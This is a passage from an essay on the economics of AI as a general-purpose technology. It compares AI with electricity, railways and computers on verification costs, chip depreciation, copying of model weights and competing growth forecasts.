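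Another of their arguments is less convincing now. They note that social media recommendation systems still need people to write perhaps a million lines of other software around the model. Coding agents can now do much of that work, but they are less helpful with a hospital's unwritten rules or a manager who doesn't want to change them.

AI can produce convincing false answers, and Frey calls the time spent checking for them the "verification tax". Frey sees this as a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. A spreadsheet could repeat a user's mistake, but it didn't make up results. Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a brief. If AI drafts it in one hour and checking takes five, the lawyer saves four hours. If checking takes ten, the lawyer loses an hour.

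The results of trials seem to depend on how easy the work is to check. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers, whose tasks were fairly standard, by about 14%. Experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI, largely because they spent time instructing, waiting for and correcting it. The second trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence of how fast programmers work with AI today.

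Frey probably makes computers sound easier than they were. In David's account, PCs displaced dedicated word processors because they could do more, but staff then had to learn new software, deal with formats and backups, and work through features they didn't need. Productivity still surged in the late 1990s. Checking AI could also become less of a burden as models make fewer mistakes or firms automate more tests. But if a court or regulator requires a person to take responsibility, that person has to understand the work well enough to sign it. Frey also worries that firms will hire fewer junior staff and eventually run short of experts who can check AI's work.

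### Producers that also compete with their customers

An AI developer can sell its model to a software company and also sell its own coding assistant to that company's customers, whereas power companies generally didn't compete with the factories that bought their electricity. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the producer and the users of a technology are separate firms.

As in the chip example from their economic model, an AI developer that runs its own coding product receives the full gain from improving the model and the product together. But an independent software company may invest less if it expects its supplier to copy any product that sells well.

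The computer industry moved in the opposite direction. According to David, Digital Equipment Corporation, the leading maker of minicomputers, had designed complete systems for newspapers, factories and service companies. From the late 1970s it moved back towards hardware and left the software to independent firms, and other American computer makers made similar decisions. AI developers might do the same if they find that serving hospitals and banks requires too much specialised knowledge of each.

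AI suppliers might also keep expanding, because the same model can write software in many fields. Competition among similar models gives customers some protection. There are few historical precedents for a supplier whose main product might become able to do its customer's job.

### Chips that age and models that copy

Railways and power grids stayed useful for decades. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same computing power costs about 23% less each year. David puts the equivalent figure for computers in the 1990s at about 20%. AI resembles computers in this respect, and the comparison with railways is misleading.

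An asset that loses value quickly has to earn more while it lasts. To make a 10% return on $100 in a year, an investor needs $13 from an asset that loses 3% of its value that year, but $33 from one that loses 23%. David used this reasoning to explain why computers appeared to earn unusually high returns for the firms that bought them. AI developers and cloud companies face the same requirement on a much larger scale.

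The fast ageing of chips can help newcomers compete, but it can also favour a leader with more revenue, which can afford to replace its chips more often. Grid connections and buildings last longer, so they may preserve an early advantage better than chips do.

Overbuilding in AI would also leave less behind than overbuilding railways did. Crafts notes that British railways attracted massive investment but earned only modest profits. The lines remained available to later users. If the AI boom ended, the buildings and power connections would keep much of their usefulness, but the chips would soon be worth far less. They could still serve customers who didn't need the newest models.

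Copying sets AI further apart from earlier technologies. A company that wants another power station has to build one, while anyone with a model's weights can copy the file. Earlier software could also be copied, but a person using a copied spreadsheet program still had to do most of the work, whereas a copied AI agent can do some of that work itself.

Copying a trained model spreads the use of AI, especially when developers publish the weights. But through a theft or leak, a rival could also obtain in minutes a model that took the developer months to train. The rival would still need chips to run many copies, and the developer would keep improving its own model. An open-weight release therefore reduces the leader's advantage from its current model more than its ability to make the next one.

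### What each view predicts for the next few years

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, with the slowest adoption in work where mistakes can do serious harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still holds that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than the models' abilities do, but it also calls advanced AI "transformative". If this view is right, most workers may use AI by 2030 while hospitals, courts and banks still restrict it heavily. The share of work hours spent using AI should also grow much more slowly than the number of users. If AI took over most routine decisions in several of these fields within three or four years, that would be strong evidence against their view.

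Frey predicts that AI will struggle to match even the short productivity surge of the computer age. Recent growth in US output per hour is already close to that surge, but growth in adjusted total factor productivity has hardly increased. A better test would compare firms over several years and count the time they spend checking AI's work. Large productivity gains in law or engineering, without a rise in serious errors, would count against Frey's prediction.

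Other writers think these comparisons miss what is new. Fang and colleagues compare AI to writing, because it extends thought where the steam engine extended muscle. In their model, AI multiplies people's mental capacity by η<sub>C</sub> and their effort by η<sub>E</sub>, and a revolution occurs when

η<sub>C</sub><sup>α</sup> η<sub>E</sub><sup>γ</sup> ≥ τ

The exponents α and γ measure how much capacity and effort matter, and τ is the threshold. If AI doubled capacity and effort and both exponents were 0.4, output would rise by about 74%. Fang and colleagues don't give a value for τ, so we can't tell from their formula whether that would be enough to reach the threshold. They expect gains to arrive sooner than in past revolutions if organisations integrate AI effectively, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that organisations will do this.

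Kishtainy regards AI as a new method of invention as well as a general-purpose technology. Earlier technologies were also methods of invention to some degree. In their draft, Jovanovic and Rousseau cite the economist Zvi Griliches, who described hybrid corn as a way of inventing better corn for particular places. Breeders still had to develop varieties for each locality. AI could follow the same pattern, providing a general method of discovery that takes years of separate work to apply in medicine, materials and energy. It would differ in kind from earlier technologies if it also got better at finding methods of discovery, as developers hope it will in AI research.

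Kishtainy expects the gains from AI to come sooner than they did with earlier technologies, though they may not be as large as enthusiasts forecast. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who devised tests for whether an economy is approaching unlimited growth and found most of the conditions far from met. Much of the economy involves physical tasks, such as cutting hair or looking after a toddler, that AI can't do by thinking alone.

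Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, cites scenarios from Anthropic in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. At those rates an economy would double in about 29, 13 or 5 years. A few years of data could fairly easily rule out the fastest-growth scenario, but would be much less useful for distinguishing slow adoption from a permanently small effect.

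Early employment data are evidence against a sudden change. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a 50% improvement in AI's efficiency that firms could use at once would cut paid hours by 4.6%, while the same improvement spread over seven years would cut them by at most about 0.23%. American payrolls showed no sudden fall through early 2026, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the same would be true if AI had no effect on payrolls.

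### Lessons for users and for developers

The history of factories applies fairly well to companies using AI, which still have to decide who does what, which records to keep and when to trust the result. New firms may again have an advantage because they have fewer old routines. By 1998, American firms started in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers on company payrolls. This happened across most industries, so it reflects the normal turnover of firms as well as computers, but it shows how much an economy can change without its older companies changing much.

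Past delays are a poor guide to how long firms will take to benefit from AI. AI users don't have to wait for wires to be installed, and AI may do some of the work that once required scarce engineers. Yet firms took years to get the full benefit of the internet, even though it also arrived quickly. Managers can still learn from electrification that reorganisation matters, though it may not take 40 years this time.

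AI developers have fewer precedents. Rivals copied EMI's scanner and sold it better, and the same could happen to them. Coyle notes that a technology can become indispensable while its producers shrink as a share of the economy. Electricity generation accounts for only about 2% of British GDP. If AI becomes as cheap as electricity, most of its value may go to users, but that could take a long time, and a developer could earn huge profits before then.

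There is no close historical precedent for a product that can do much of the research for its successor and that its developer also sells to rivals, who can use it to develop their own. The owner of a steam engine could not copy it overnight and set a thousand copies to work designing a better one. An AI developer with enough chips can do this, and how much it gains depends on whether the copies can find good ideas that its rivals don't soon learn.
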